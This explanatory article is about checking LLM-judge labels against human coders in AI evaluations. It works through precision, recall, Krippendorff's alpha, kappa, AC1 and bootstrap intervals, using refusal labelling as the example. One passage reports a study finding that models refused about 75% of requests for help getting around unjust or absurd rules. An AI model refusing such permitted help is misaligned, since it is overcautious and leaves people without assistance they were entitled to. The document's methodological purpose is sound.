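# Human validation of automated labels in AI evaluations: Krippendorff's alpha, weighted precision and thresholds fixed in advance

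## Why do people check the automated labels in AI evaluations?

An AI evaluation is a test in which researchers give a model a set of questions or requests and measure how it responds. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score because they either match the key or don't. Free-text responses are harder because someone has to read each one and decide what kind of response it is, such as whether the model refused a dangerous request or apologised and then provided half of what the user wanted. At one minute per response, a person would need more than four working weeks to get through 10,000 of them.

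Evaluators usually have a program read and label the responses. This automated labeller is most often another large language model (LLM), which many papers call an "LLM judge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, supports grading this way because it scales to large numbers of responses and treats different models alike. But the network's guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026), also advises validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The guide mainly covers capability tests and excludes refusal testing, but the advice applies there too, because readers couldn't tell from a table of results if a tenth of the labels behind it were wrong.

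### A running example

Suppose a team sends 2,000 harmful requests to each of five models and collects 10,000 responses. An automated labeller marks 6,000 of them as refused, 1,000 as partly complied and 3,000 as complied, so the team reports a refusal rate of 60%. If some of the labels are wrong, the true refusal rate may differ from 60%.

To find out, the team draws 200 of the 10,000 responses at random. Two coders, people who assign classes by following written rules, label all 200 separately. Their rules make up the codebook, which defines each class and settles borderline cases, such as the response that opens with an apology and then gives the instructions anyway. Where the coders differ, they go through a further step, adjudication, to arrive at one label. The outcome for each response is its reference label, the human label against which the team scores the automated one. Cross-tabulating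 the two sets of labels gives a confusion matrix. (To keep the sums easy, the invented sample has the same mix of automated labels as the full data.)

| Automated label | Reference: refused | Reference: partly complied | Reference: complied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 108 | 9 | 3 | 120 |
| Partly complied | 4 | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| Complied | 1 | 5 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 113 | 26 | 61 | 200 |

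In the top row, the labeller marked 120 responses as refused and 108 of them were refusals, so its precision for that class is 108/120, or 0.90. In the first column, the coders found 113 refusals and the labeller identified 108 of them, so its recall is 108/113, or 0.96. Assigning a label too freely lowers precision, and assigning it too sparingly lowers recall. The bottom row gives an estimate of prevalence, the share of all responses that belong to a class. For refusals it is 113 out of 200, or 56.5%, a little under the 60% that the team announced.

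The automated labels do poorly on the middle class, partly complied, with a precision of 12/20 (0.60) and a recall of 12/26 (0.46). Of the 26 real partial compliances, 14 received another label, and nine of those were labelled as refusals. Yet the automated and human labels agree on 174 of the 200 responses, or 87%. A small class can have a high error rate without changing overall agreement much, so each class has to be checked separately.

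The same pattern appears in a real matrix from *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), where a person relabelled 521 bibliography fields that an LLM had sorted into three classes. The person and the LLM agreed on 80% of the fields, but the LLM's precision, calculated from the published matrix, was 0.95 for one class and 0.62 for another.

### Three questions behind one word

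Papers tend to report "agreement" without explaining what it is evidence of. The 60% can mislead in three separate ways, and a good figure for one doesn't rule out the other two.

The coders may disagree. If two attentive people using the same codebook often disagree about what counts as partial compliance, the labeller has no stable answer to match. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the coders agree. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and the next section works through the formula. Many of the studies below instead use Cohen's kappa, a related measure for two raters that also equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

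Measuring how well people agree with each other helps to interpret how well an automated labeller agrees with them. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated the same responses, and the correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.967. Inconsistency among the people was therefore unlikely to explain why LLM ratings differed from theirs. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether models hold a position or capitulate under attack. On a small overlap set of 30 items, kappa was 0.395 between the two human coders and between 0.405 and 0.469 between the automated labeller and the coders. The labeller's low kappa is thus not enough to show that it was poor, since the coders agreed no better with each other. Most of the disagreement was about partial capitulation, a class similar to the one that causes trouble in the running example.

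The automated labeller may not agree with the human coders. Precision measures how far to trust a label the labeller has assigned, and recall measures what share of the responses that should have the label received it. Alpha between the coders measures neither, because the labeller took no part in their coding. Two people can agree perfectly about 200 responses even if the labeller got half of them wrong. Some papers also compute alpha or kappa between the labeller and a person, so it helps to check whose labels each agreement figure compares.

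Finally, the classes may not capture what the study claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses the standard term, construct validity, for whether a test measures what it is intended to measure. If a codebook defined a refusal as any response containing the words "I can't", the coders and the labeller would all agree almost perfectly, but the refusal rate would still include every response that says "I can't" and then complies. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) argues more generally that mechanical rules like this are trivial to replicate but usually less valid.

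*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted responses to harmful requests into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance, and found that models sometimes announce a refusal but supply the content anyway, or do the reverse. Its codebook therefore classifies responses by what they deliver, regardless of what they announce. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a program that looked for contradictions in the output of cooperating AI agents. Because of the definition it used, the program counted an agent's report of a teammate's mistake as a hallucination by that agent. Coders who applied the same definition faithfully would have made the same error and agreed with the program.

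### Why each task needs its own check

Checking a labeller again can be worthwhile even if it did well in an earlier study. The best-known evidence for this is now old. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, had GPT-4, then the strongest LLM available, redo 27 labelling tasks from 11 datasets behind published social science articles. All the data came from password-protected archives or directly from researchers, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have been trained on the answers. For each task, they revised the instructions using 250 texts and then measured performance on 1,000 new ones.

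Across the 27 tasks, GPT-4's median accuracy was 0.85, its median recall 0.83 and its median precision 0.65. On nine tasks, precision or recall fell below 0.5, so GPT-4 missed more than half of the true cases, produced more false ones than true ones, or both. Performance also varied between tasks within a single collection of political speeches, where the F1 score (an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low) was 0.811 on one task and 0.259 on another. Rewriting the instructions helped only a little.

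Models have improved a great deal since then, and Nakamura and colleagues tested newer ones. The three researchers and 13 LLMs used the same codebooks to label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, agreed with the people roughly as well as the people agreed with one another. But agreement varied widely by task. Alpha among the three people ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to -0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, their alpha averaged 0.61, and the recent models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, the human average was 0.28, and the models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

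From this, Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when an LLM and a person disagree, the LLM may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and the rule may allow both readings. That seems right, and it challenges the practice of scoring labellers against human labels. Hegghammer (2026), in *Offline HTML for human validation*, also reports more than one case in which human labels were less accurate than the LLM's. This is a reason not to treat the reference label as the truth, but it is a weak argument against checking. A team with a new task does not know whether the task resembles negative campaigning or emotive rhetoric until people have coded some of the data, and Nakamura and colleagues include a human-coded random sample in their recommended workflow. Rewriting the codebook can also change the result. When they clarified the rules for one task, alpha among the people rose from about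 0.27 to 0.64 and most recent models improved, but two of the smaller ones got worse. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, found an LLM more accurate than linguists in training but still recommends case-by-case validation.

A labeller can also be good at answering one question and mediocre at another about the same responses. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked whether models refuse to help people get around rules that are unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to impose them. They ran 18 model configurations and had GPT-5.4 label each response in three fields. The first gave the response type as "helps", "hard refusal" or "deflects". The second was a yes-or-no field for whether the model engaged with the reasons for doubting the rule, and the third flagged whether a refusal appealed to some harm independent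 of the rule.

Two reviewers then checked 200 of these labelled cases. On response type, kappa between GPT-5.4 and each reviewer was 0.891 and 0.933, about as high as the 0.883 between the reviewers themselves. It was lower on engagement (0.591 and 0.514) and independent harm (0.557 and 0.495), mainly because GPT-5.4 labelled engagement and harm as present where the reviewers did not. Its negative labels were far more reliable, matching the reviewers' consensus 96% of the time for engagement and 100% for harm.

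The two findings are not equally well supported, though a reader who saw only the 0.89 and 0.93 would have trusted them equally. The headline finding, that models refused 75.4% of such requests, relies on the response-type labels, which are well supported. It also counts deflections as refusals, and kappa can't show whether that choice is right. The second finding, that models engaged with the case against the rule in 57.5% of responses, relies on positive engagement labels. GPT-5.4 assigned these too freely, so the true share is probably lower.

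Agreement between human and automated labels was also uneven in other studies. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), the labels matched on all 200 responses when there were two classes, and on 83.3% of a different sample when there were three. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of invented code, agreement was 94% on the outcome of a response but 67% on the type of behaviour among responses that both the human and automated labels classed as hallucinations. The paper therefore describes its results on behaviour as indicative rather than exact.

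### The procedure in order

A team that wants to check its labels goes through six steps, and much of the value lies in not swapping them round.

1. Write the codebook and try it out on responses that will not be in the validation sample. Li and colleagues did three rounds of pilot coding on 20 to 25 responses, revising the rules after each. They put 25 of these early examples into the automated labeller's instructions and kept all of them out of the 100 responses they later used to test it.

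2. Set the thresholds, meaning the values of alpha and precision that the labels must reach for the team to accept them. Studies choose different measures here. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, gave its automated scorer targets of at least 0.60 for kappa and 0.80 for recall.

3. Draw the sample by chance from the full data, with enough responses from every class. The 200 in the running example included only 20 with the label partly complied, too few to say much. A team that cares about that class would draw extra responses from it and then weight the results back to the proportions in the full data, which is the idea behind weighted precision.

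4. Code blind. The coders work separately, without seeing the automated labels or knowing which model wrote what. For *CheckerBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can write tools that find faults in code, three people labelled every item while the automated labels, the reasons given for them and the identities of the models stayed hidden. The equipment can be simple: Hegghammer sends coders a web page that opens offline, shows one item at a time beside the definitions, and exports a file that a program can match to the automated labels.

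5. Compute alpha from the coders' original labels, before adjudication, because adjudication removes the very disagreement that alpha measures. Then adjudicate, and compute precision for each class against the reference labels.

6. Report the figure for every class and every field, including any that fell below its threshold, together with the codebook and the number of responses behind each figure.

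## How is Krippendorff's alpha calculated for two coders?

Two coders who labelled responses at random would still agree on some of them, so a raw percentage of agreement makes coders look more consistent than they are. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this by comparing how often the coders disagreed with how often they would have disagreed if someone had shuffled all their labels and dealt them out again:

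alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance if the labels were shuffled. Alpha is 1 when Dₒ is 0, falls to 0 when Dₒ equals Dₑ, and is negative when Dₒ exceeds Dₑ.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) includes a small example that shows how much the correction for chance agreement can matter. Two observers, Meg and Owen, each label ten items 0 or 1, and they agree on six. Alpha is only 0.095, because 14 of their 20 values are zeros and shuffled values would agree about 56% of the time.

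Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, developed alpha for content analysis, in which trained readers sort texts or images into classes. It goes back to a paper he published in 1970 and to his textbook *Content Analysis*. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) did much to spread its use by proposing it as the field's standard when researchers had dozens of rival measures to choose from. Hayes and Krippendorff also released KALPHA, a free add-on for two common statistics packages that couldn't calculate alpha.

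### Building the coincidence matrix

Suppose two coders label 100 responses as "refused" or "complied". They agree on "refused" for 45 and on "complied" for 45, and they disagree on the remaining 10.

The calculation starts from a coincidence matrix, a table that counts pairs of labels. Take each response and write down its two labels in both orders. A response that both coders called refused adds two refused–refused pairs. A response on which they differed adds one refused–complied pair and one complied–refused pair. The 100 responses produce this table:

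| | Refused | Complied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Complied | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Each response appears in the coincidence matrix twice, once for each order of its two labels, because neither coder is the standard for the other. The coders are interchangeable, unlike the two sides of a confusion matrix, so the matrix doesn't record which coder gave which label. Its totals count the 200 labels, not the responses.

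The observed disagreement is the share of pairs off the diagonal, 20/200 or 0.10. That is the same as 10 responses out of 100.

For the expected disagreement, imagine putting all 200 labels in a bag and drawing two, without returning the first. The chance of drawing "refused" and then "complied" is 100/200 × 100/199, and the reverse order is equally likely, so:

Dₑ = 2 × 100 × 100 / (200 × 199) = 0.5025

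The 199 is there because a label can't be paired with itself. Alpha is then 1 − 0.10/0.5025, or 0.801. The coders disagreed about a fifth as often as they would have if the labels had been shuffled.

### When some disagreements are worse than others

With two classes, every disagreement is the same size. With three it may not be. If one coder says "refused" and the other says "complied", they have read the response in opposite ways, whereas "refused" against "partly complied" may be a quibble over a borderline case. Alpha can reflect this through a distance function, written δ², which sets the cost of each kind of disagreement. The general formulas are:

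Dₒ = Σ o(c,k) × δ²(c,k) / n

Dₑ = Σ n(c) × n(k) × δ²(c,k) / (n × (n − 1))

Here o(c,k) is the number in the cell for classes c and k, n(c) and n(k) are the totals for those classes, and n is the total number of paired labels. The sums run over every cell of the matrix.

For nominal classes, which have no order, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't, as in the two-class example. For ordinal classes, which have an order, Krippendorff bases the distance on how many labels lie between the two classes. To calculate it, one adds up the labels in the two classes and in any class between them, subtracts half the labels in the two classes themselves, and squares the result.

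In an invented example, two pairs of coders each label 100 responses and disagree on 12. The two coders in each pair together use "refused" 80 times, "partly complied" 40 times and "complied" 80 times. Pair A's disagreements are all one step apart on this scale, and pair B's are all two steps apart.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both refused | 37 | 34 |
| Both partly complied | 14 | 20 |
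| Both complied | 37 | 34 |
| Refused against partly complied | 6 | 0 |
| Partly complied against complied | 6 | 0 |
| Refused against complied | 0 | 12 |
| Nominal alpha | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.93 | 0.70 |

The distance from refused to partly complied is (80 + 40 − 60)², or 3,600, and the distance from partly complied to complied is the same. The distance from refused to complied is (80 + 40 + 80 − 80)², or 14,400. A two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement, so two pairs of coders with the same nominal alpha can have different ordinal alphas.

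The ratio is exactly four only because the two outer classes are equally common. With the proportions from the earlier example (113 refused, 26 partly complied, 61 complied), confusing refused with partly complied would count about two and a half times as much as confusing partly complied with complied, because there are more refusals.

Some software defines the ordinal distance differently. *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021), which describes an R package, lists an ordinal distance that spaces neighbouring classes equally. Krippendorff calls this the interval distance. On Krippendorff's demonstration data, with four observers and 12 items, alpha is 0.743 with the nominal distance, 0.815 with the ordinal and 0.849 with the interval, so two programs both set to "ordinal" could give different results.

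Alpha can differ widely depending on whether the same ratings are treated as ordinal or nominal data. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers rate newspaper articles on how they portrayed a political challenger, using a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 as ordinal data and 0.48 as nominal data, because most disagreements were between neighbouring points. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know which one is being reported. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, favour weighted measures such as alpha for many labelling tasks, but concede that the weights make the value harder to interpret.

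The choice of distance should depend on what the classes mean. *Rating Roulette* (2025), which tests how consistent LLM judges are with themselves, uses nominal or ordinal distance according to the type of rating. The classes "refused", "partly complied" and "complied" have a natural order, so ordinal distance suits them. The response types in *Blind Refusal* ("helps", "hard refusal" and "deflects") don't obviously have one, so nominal distance is safer.

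The required data layout also differs between programs. The Python code in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) puts coders in rows and items in columns, and explicitly states the level of measurement. Hughes's package requires items in rows and coders in columns. If the table is the wrong way round, the program would treat items as coders and coders as items.

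### Missing labels

If only one of the two coders labels a response, there is no pair of labels to compare, so the response is excluded from the whole calculation, including the class totals used for Dₑ. If coder A labels all 100 responses and coder B labels 96 of them, alpha uses 96 responses and 192 labels.

With three or more coders, a response stays in the calculation as long as it has at least two labels. Each ordered pair of its labels counts for 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of labels it received. Suppose four people label a response, and three choose class 2 while one chooses class 3. That makes 12 ordered pairs, each counting for 1/3, so the response adds 2 to the cell where both labels are class 2 and 1 to each of the two mixed cells. The total is 4, one for each label. This weighting is useful even in a two-coder design if a third person codes part of the sample. *From Reliance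 to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, used alpha partly because the number of people who labelled each transcript varied.

The same study could not estimate alpha for 13 of its 49 codes, none of which had a confirmed instance in the final data. If every label in the sample is "absent", observed and expected disagreement are both zero and the formula becomes 0/0. Krippendorff defines alpha as 0 in that case. Rare classes cause a milder form of the problem, which the next section covers.

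Ratings missing at random have little effect on alpha. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, deleted up to half the ratings at random from simulated panels of five or ten raters, and the average error in alpha stayed below 1%. Gaps that aren't random can inflate alpha. If coder B in the two-class example had left blank five of the ten responses on which the coders differed, alpha would have risen from 0.801 to about 0.895, even though the coders were no more consistent. If "can't tell" is a real judgement about a response, it is better to make it a separate class than to let coders leave a blank.

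### Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa on the same data

Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa are closely related to alpha for two coders and nominal classes. Both use the formula (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ), where Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. This formula expresses the same idea as alpha in terms of agreement. The three measures differ in how they estimate chance agreement.

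Pi also uses both coders' pooled labels, but its expected agreement is calculated as if the first label drawn were put back before the second draw. In the two-class example, this makes the expected agreement exactly 0.5 and pi 0.800. Alpha minus pi is always (1 − pi)/n, which is 0.001 in this example, with 200 labels, and approaches zero as the number of labels grows.

Kappa calculates the agreement expected by chance from each coder's own class shares. It multiplies coder A's share of refusals by coder B's share, does the same for each other class and adds up the products. If each coder said "refused" on five of the 10 disagreements, both have 50 refusals and kappa is 0.800. If coder A said "refused" on all 10, coder A has 55 refusals, coder B has 45 and kappa is 0.802.

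| | Disagreements split 5 and 5 | All 10 in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A's refusals | 50 | 55 |
| Coder B's refusals | 50 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.800 | 0.802 |
| Scott's pi | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.801 | 0.801 |

Kappa's expected agreement has dropped from 0.5 to 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.495, so the same 90% agreement gives a slightly higher kappa. Pi and alpha stay the same because the pooled totals are still 100 and 100. Artstein and Poesio note that kappa is never lower than pi, and that the two are equal when both coders use the classes in the same proportions.

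Hayes and Krippendorff regard this as a serious defect, because a consistent difference in strictness between two coders raises kappa even though it is evidence of unreliable data. They were not neutral, since Krippendorff had invented the alternative, and weighted versions of kappa for ordered classes weaken their complaint that it handles only nominal data. Kappa is arguably the better description of how much two particular people agree beyond chance. But a team validating labels wants to know whether the codebook would produce the same labels if other people used it. The answer shouldn't depend on who the two coders were, so pooling makes more sense.

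In most AI evaluations, the choice between pi, alpha and kappa will hardly matter. They differ more when the sample is small and the disagreements mostly go in one direction. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) gives an example in which two people screened 15 papers for a literature review. They disagreed on five, and in all five the same person wanted to keep the paper. Pi is 0.32, alpha 0.34 and kappa 0.39. If the five disagreements had split three to two, kappa would have been 0.32, the same as pi.

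None of the three figures shows that the disagreements ran in one direction, which may be the most useful fact for a team to know. Ten disagreements in one direction suggest that the coders read a rule differently, which a clearer codebook might fix, whereas ten scattered ones could be slips of attention. Krippendorff's *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) proposes reporting separate measures of the two kinds of disagreement beside alpha. For two coders and a few classes, printing the cross-table of coder A against coder B is simpler.

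### How uncertain is the figure?

The 0.801 comes from 100 responses, and another 100 would have given a somewhat different value. No exact formula for alpha's sampling distribution is known, so researchers usually estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the full data and draws from it again and again:

1. Draw 100 responses at random from the 100, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will come up twice or more and others not at all. Keep both coders' labels with each response.
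2. Calculate alpha for this new set.
3. Repeat several thousand times and sort the results. The values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% are the ends of a 95% interval.

For the two-class example, the interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.90. With 200 responses and the same rate of disagreement, it would run from about 0.71 to 0.88. That is still wide, so readers need to see the interval when a team reports an alpha of 0.80.

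The bootstrap also estimates the probability that the true alpha is below a required minimum. For their newspaper data, Hayes and Krippendorff put that probability at about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and about 95% for a minimum of 0.80.

Those numbers may understate the uncertainty in alpha. They come from Krippendorff's own algorithm, which draws pairs of labels instead of whole responses and holds the expected disagreement fixed. When Zapf and colleagues tried it on simulated data, its 95% intervals typically contained the true value about 60% of the time. Krippendorff (2006), in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units*, revised the method in 2016, but in Hughes's tests the revised version's 95% intervals still contained the true value only 74% of the time. Drawing whole responses worked well in both sets of simulations.

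The fault should matter less with two coders than with the three to ten raters that Zapf and colleagues simulated, because two coders produce only one pair per response, so drawing pairs is almost the same as drawing responses. Drawing whole responses is no harder, though, and avoids the fault. Neither method gives a useful interval when alpha is exactly 1, because every redrawn set also gives 1. The interval then has no width, even though perfect agreement on 30 responses doesn't prove perfect agreement on 10,000.

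The procedure above assumes that the responses are independent, which is often untrue. If five models answer the same ambiguous prompt, the coders may disagree about all five answers for the same reason. The bootstrap should then draw prompts at random with replacement and include, for each draw, all the coded responses to that prompt with both coders' labels. Vanbelle (2017) describes this clustered bootstrap for kappa in *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* and notes that it extends easily to other measures.

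Vanbelle also gives the usual rule of thumb for how much clustering matters, the design effect, which is 1 + r × (m − 1), where m is the number of responses per prompt and r measures how similar one coder's labels are across responses to the same prompt. With five responses per prompt and r at 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so 200 responses give roughly as much information as 90 independent ones.

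How much this matters depends on how the team drew its sample. A random 200 of the running example's 10,000 responses would contain only about eight pairs that share a prompt, so accounting for them would barely change the interval. If the team had instead picked 40 prompts and coded all five models' answers to each, treating the 200 responses as independent could make the interval much too narrow.

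Some recent AI evaluations resample this way, though for other statistics. *Visible AI assistant outputs in psychosocial risk management* (2026) resampled whole conversations to get intervals for weighted kappa, and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) resampled whole submissions for one of its agreement figures. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks models on their research ideas, compared the two approaches. Its 1,200 comparisons were in groups of six that shared background literature, and resampling the groups widened the intervals around the models' scores by 11% to 27%.

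A team may also want to compare two alphas from the same responses, for instance before and after replacing one coder with an LLM. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) uses the same resampled items for both groups of coders in every round, so that a batch of unusually hard items lowers both alphas and isn't mistaken for a difference between the groups.

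## How high must alpha be, and when does it mislead?

Alpha is usually expected to reach at least 0.800, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Both thresholds come from Krippendorff. The 2004 edition of his *Content Analysis*, as quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*, calls the first "customary" and the second the "lowest conceivable limit". Coders disagree a third as often as shuffled labels would at 0.667, and a fifth as often at 0.800.

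### Where the numbers come from

*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.8 threshold to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook. Krippendorff observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. The number came from content analysis practice at the time, not from a theory of how much error is acceptable. The observation also concerned correlations, whereas most AI evaluations report a rate, such as the share of requests a model refused.

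Krippendorff allows other values. Hayes and Krippendorff ask whether the unreliability is tolerable for the analysis that follows. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a manual page for text-coding software, describes a table in which Krippendorff gives the sample sizes needed for minimum alphas of 0.667, 0.800 and 0.900, so some studies evidently need more than the customary value. The minimum should be higher when a wrong conclusion would do more harm.

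Reidsma and Carletta doubt that any single cut-off can work. They simulated 3,000 items with five possible labels, corrupted the labels to imitate careless coders, and trained a small neural network on the result. If the errors were random, the network learned the true pattern well even when kappa was low. If the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. It then looked more accurate than it was, because the test labels had the same fault. When the true pattern was weak, this happened even at a kappa above 0.8. An automated labeller could also look more accurate than it is if a team tuned and tested it on labels from the same coders.

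Whether alpha is high enough also depends on which labels the analysis uses. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.571 for a single annotator's grade on a scale from 0 to 4, and acknowledges that this is below the level Krippendorff treats as reliable. But its analyses used panel averages and majority verdicts, and the averages had a reliability of 0.802 on a different measure. A team that uses one coder's labels for most of its data can't cite a panel's reliability as evidence that those labels are reliable.

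### The same 90% with a rare class

In the example from the previous section, two coders agreed on 90 of 100 responses and alpha was 0.801. Now suppose refusals are rare. Both coders say "refused" on 2 responses, both say "complied" on 88, and they differ on 10.

| | Balanced classes | Rare refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Both said "refused" | 45 | 2 |
| Both said "complied" | 45 | 88 |
| Coders differed | 10 | 10 |
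| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| "Refused" labels, out of 200 | 100 | 14 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.503 | 0.131 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.801 | 0.236 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

For two coders and two classes, Krippendorff gives a short form of the calculation. Multiply the number of disagreements by one less than the number of labels, divide by the product of the two class totals, and subtract the result from 1:

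alpha = 1 − (199 × 10) / (14 × 186) = 0.236

The coders disagreed as often as before, but labels paired at random would now disagree much less often. Because 186 of the 200 labels are "complied", two labels drawn at random would match about 87% of the time, so the coders' 90% agreement is only slightly better than chance.

Alpha is also much less stable in the rare-class sample. If one coder had changed one label so that the coders agreed on a third refusal, alpha would have risen from 0.236 to 0.355. The same change in the balanced sample would have raised it from 0.801 to 0.821. A bootstrap interval for the rare-class alpha runs from just below zero to about 0.55, so this sample of 100 responses is too small to show whether the coders are useless or mediocre at finding refusals.

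### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a measure called AC1 to avoid this drop. It has the same form as pi and kappa, (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ), but a different estimate of chance agreement:

Aₑ = Σ π(k) × (1 − π(k)) / (q − 1)

Here π(k) is the share of all labels, from both coders, that fall in class k, and q is the number of classes. In the rare-class example, "refused" has a share of 14/200, or 0.07, and "complied" has 0.93. The calculation is:

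Aₑ = 0.07 × 0.93 + 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.130

AC1 = (0.90 − 0.130) / (1 − 0.130) = 0.885

The formula is based on the idea that coders guess only on the responses they find hard, so luck can explain only a small part of their agreement. With two classes, a guess matches half the time. The formula estimates the share of guesses as 4 × π × (1 − π), which is 26% here, so its estimate of chance agreement is half of that, 0.130. Alpha's estimate for the same data is 0.869. This difference accounts for almost all of the gap between alpha's 0.236 and the formula's 0.885.

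### Two readings of the same labels

Gwet and other critics, including the communication researchers Xinshu Zhao, Guangchao Feng and colleagues, think alpha is unfair to coders whose sample happens to be skewed. People who read each response and recognise that 88 plainly comply aren't guessing, so it seems wrong to attribute nearly all of their agreement to chance. *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark for explanations in chemistry, likewise says that alpha and weighted kappa "subtract an inflated chance term".

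The example partly supports the critics. Suppose each coder labels 95% of responses correctly in either class and makes mistakes independently of the other. In a sample with 50 refusals and 50 compliances, they would on average agree on about 45 of each and differ on 9 or 10. With 2 refusals and 98 compliances, they would agree on about 2 refusals and 88 compliances and again differ on 9 or 10. These counts match the two columns of the table, so the same two people, working equally carefully, could have produced both. An alpha of 0.236 therefore does not prove that they coded badly.

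Defenders of alpha focus on the class that matters, which here is refusals. Of the 12 responses that at least one coder labelled "refused", the coders agreed on only 2. They have shown that they can recognise a typical compliance, which is easy when nearly every response is one, but not that they can find a refusal. Hayes and Krippendorff say a reliability measure should be zero when the labels have no relation to the items. They criticise an older measure, Bennett's S, partly because rarely used classes inflate it.

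AC1 does badly on this test. If two coders never read the responses and each marked a random 7% as refused, they would agree about 87% of the time and their alpha would be about zero. Their AC1 would be about 0.85, almost as high as the 0.885 in the example. This happens because Gwet's estimate of guessing depends only on how evenly the labels are split. The estimate is low for coders who guess but give most responses the same label, and it is at its highest for an evenly split sample, even if the coders label it correctly.

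The assumption of 95% accuracy also supports alpha's defenders. In the sample with 2 refusals, each coder would label about 7 responses "refused", and only about 28% of those labels would be right, compared with 95% in the balanced sample. The coders are equally skilled in both cases, but alpha reflects how much less trustworthy their "refused" labels are in the first.

The more useful reading depends on what the team wants to report. In the rare-class example, the refusal rate could be from 2% to 12%, depending on how adjudication settles the 10 disagreements. That range is too wide for comparing two models that rarely refuse. The compliance rate would be between 88% and 98%, which might be good enough for a team that only wants to know whether a model usually complies. When the study is about the rare class, as safety evaluations often are, the defenders have the better case.

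### What happened in four political science studies

Nakamura and colleagues found the same pattern in real labels. In four of their 14 replications, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, meaning that the text contained the concept. Raw agreement among the three human coders was above 85% in all four, but alpha was below 0.45. The last row of this table shows a fifth replication for comparison.

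| Concept | Mean pairwise agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial issues | 0.900 | 0.372 |
| Western dysfunction | 0.887 | 0.392 |
| Climate security | 0.873 | 0.431 |
| Fund allocation | 0.853 | 0.382 |
| Fiscal policy | 0.880 | 0.734 |

The coders agreed slightly more often about commercial issues than about fiscal policy, yet alpha was half as high for commercial issues. Judging by the published figures, about a third of the labels were positive for fiscal policy, compared with about 9% for commercial issues.

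Nakamura and colleagues attribute the low alphas partly to this imbalance and warn that, with 100 texts, changing a single label can shift alpha greatly. They note that their coders had no training, pilot round or discussion, so a trained team would probably have done better. The disagreement still matters despite the imbalance, because the published figures imply that when one coder marked a text as positive for commercial issues, another coder agreed only a little over 40% of the time.

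### Changing the sample changes alpha

Because alpha falls when a class is rare, a team can raise it by putting more of that class in the sample. In the next table, the two coders are still each right 95% of the time, and only the share of real refusals among the responses they label varies. The figures are those expected from a large sample.

| Real refusals in the sample | Raw agreement | Alpha | AC1 | One coder's "refused" labels that are right |
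|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90.5% | 0.25 | 0.89 | 28% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 68% |
| 25% | 90.5% | 0.76 | 0.84 | 86% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 95% |

With the same coders and codebook, alpha is below 0.667 on the first two samples, above 0.667 on the third and above 0.800 on the fourth. A threshold of 0.800 therefore means little unless the team also states what the sample contained. Switching to AC1 doesn't solve this problem, because AC1 falls slightly as the "refused" labels become more trustworthy.

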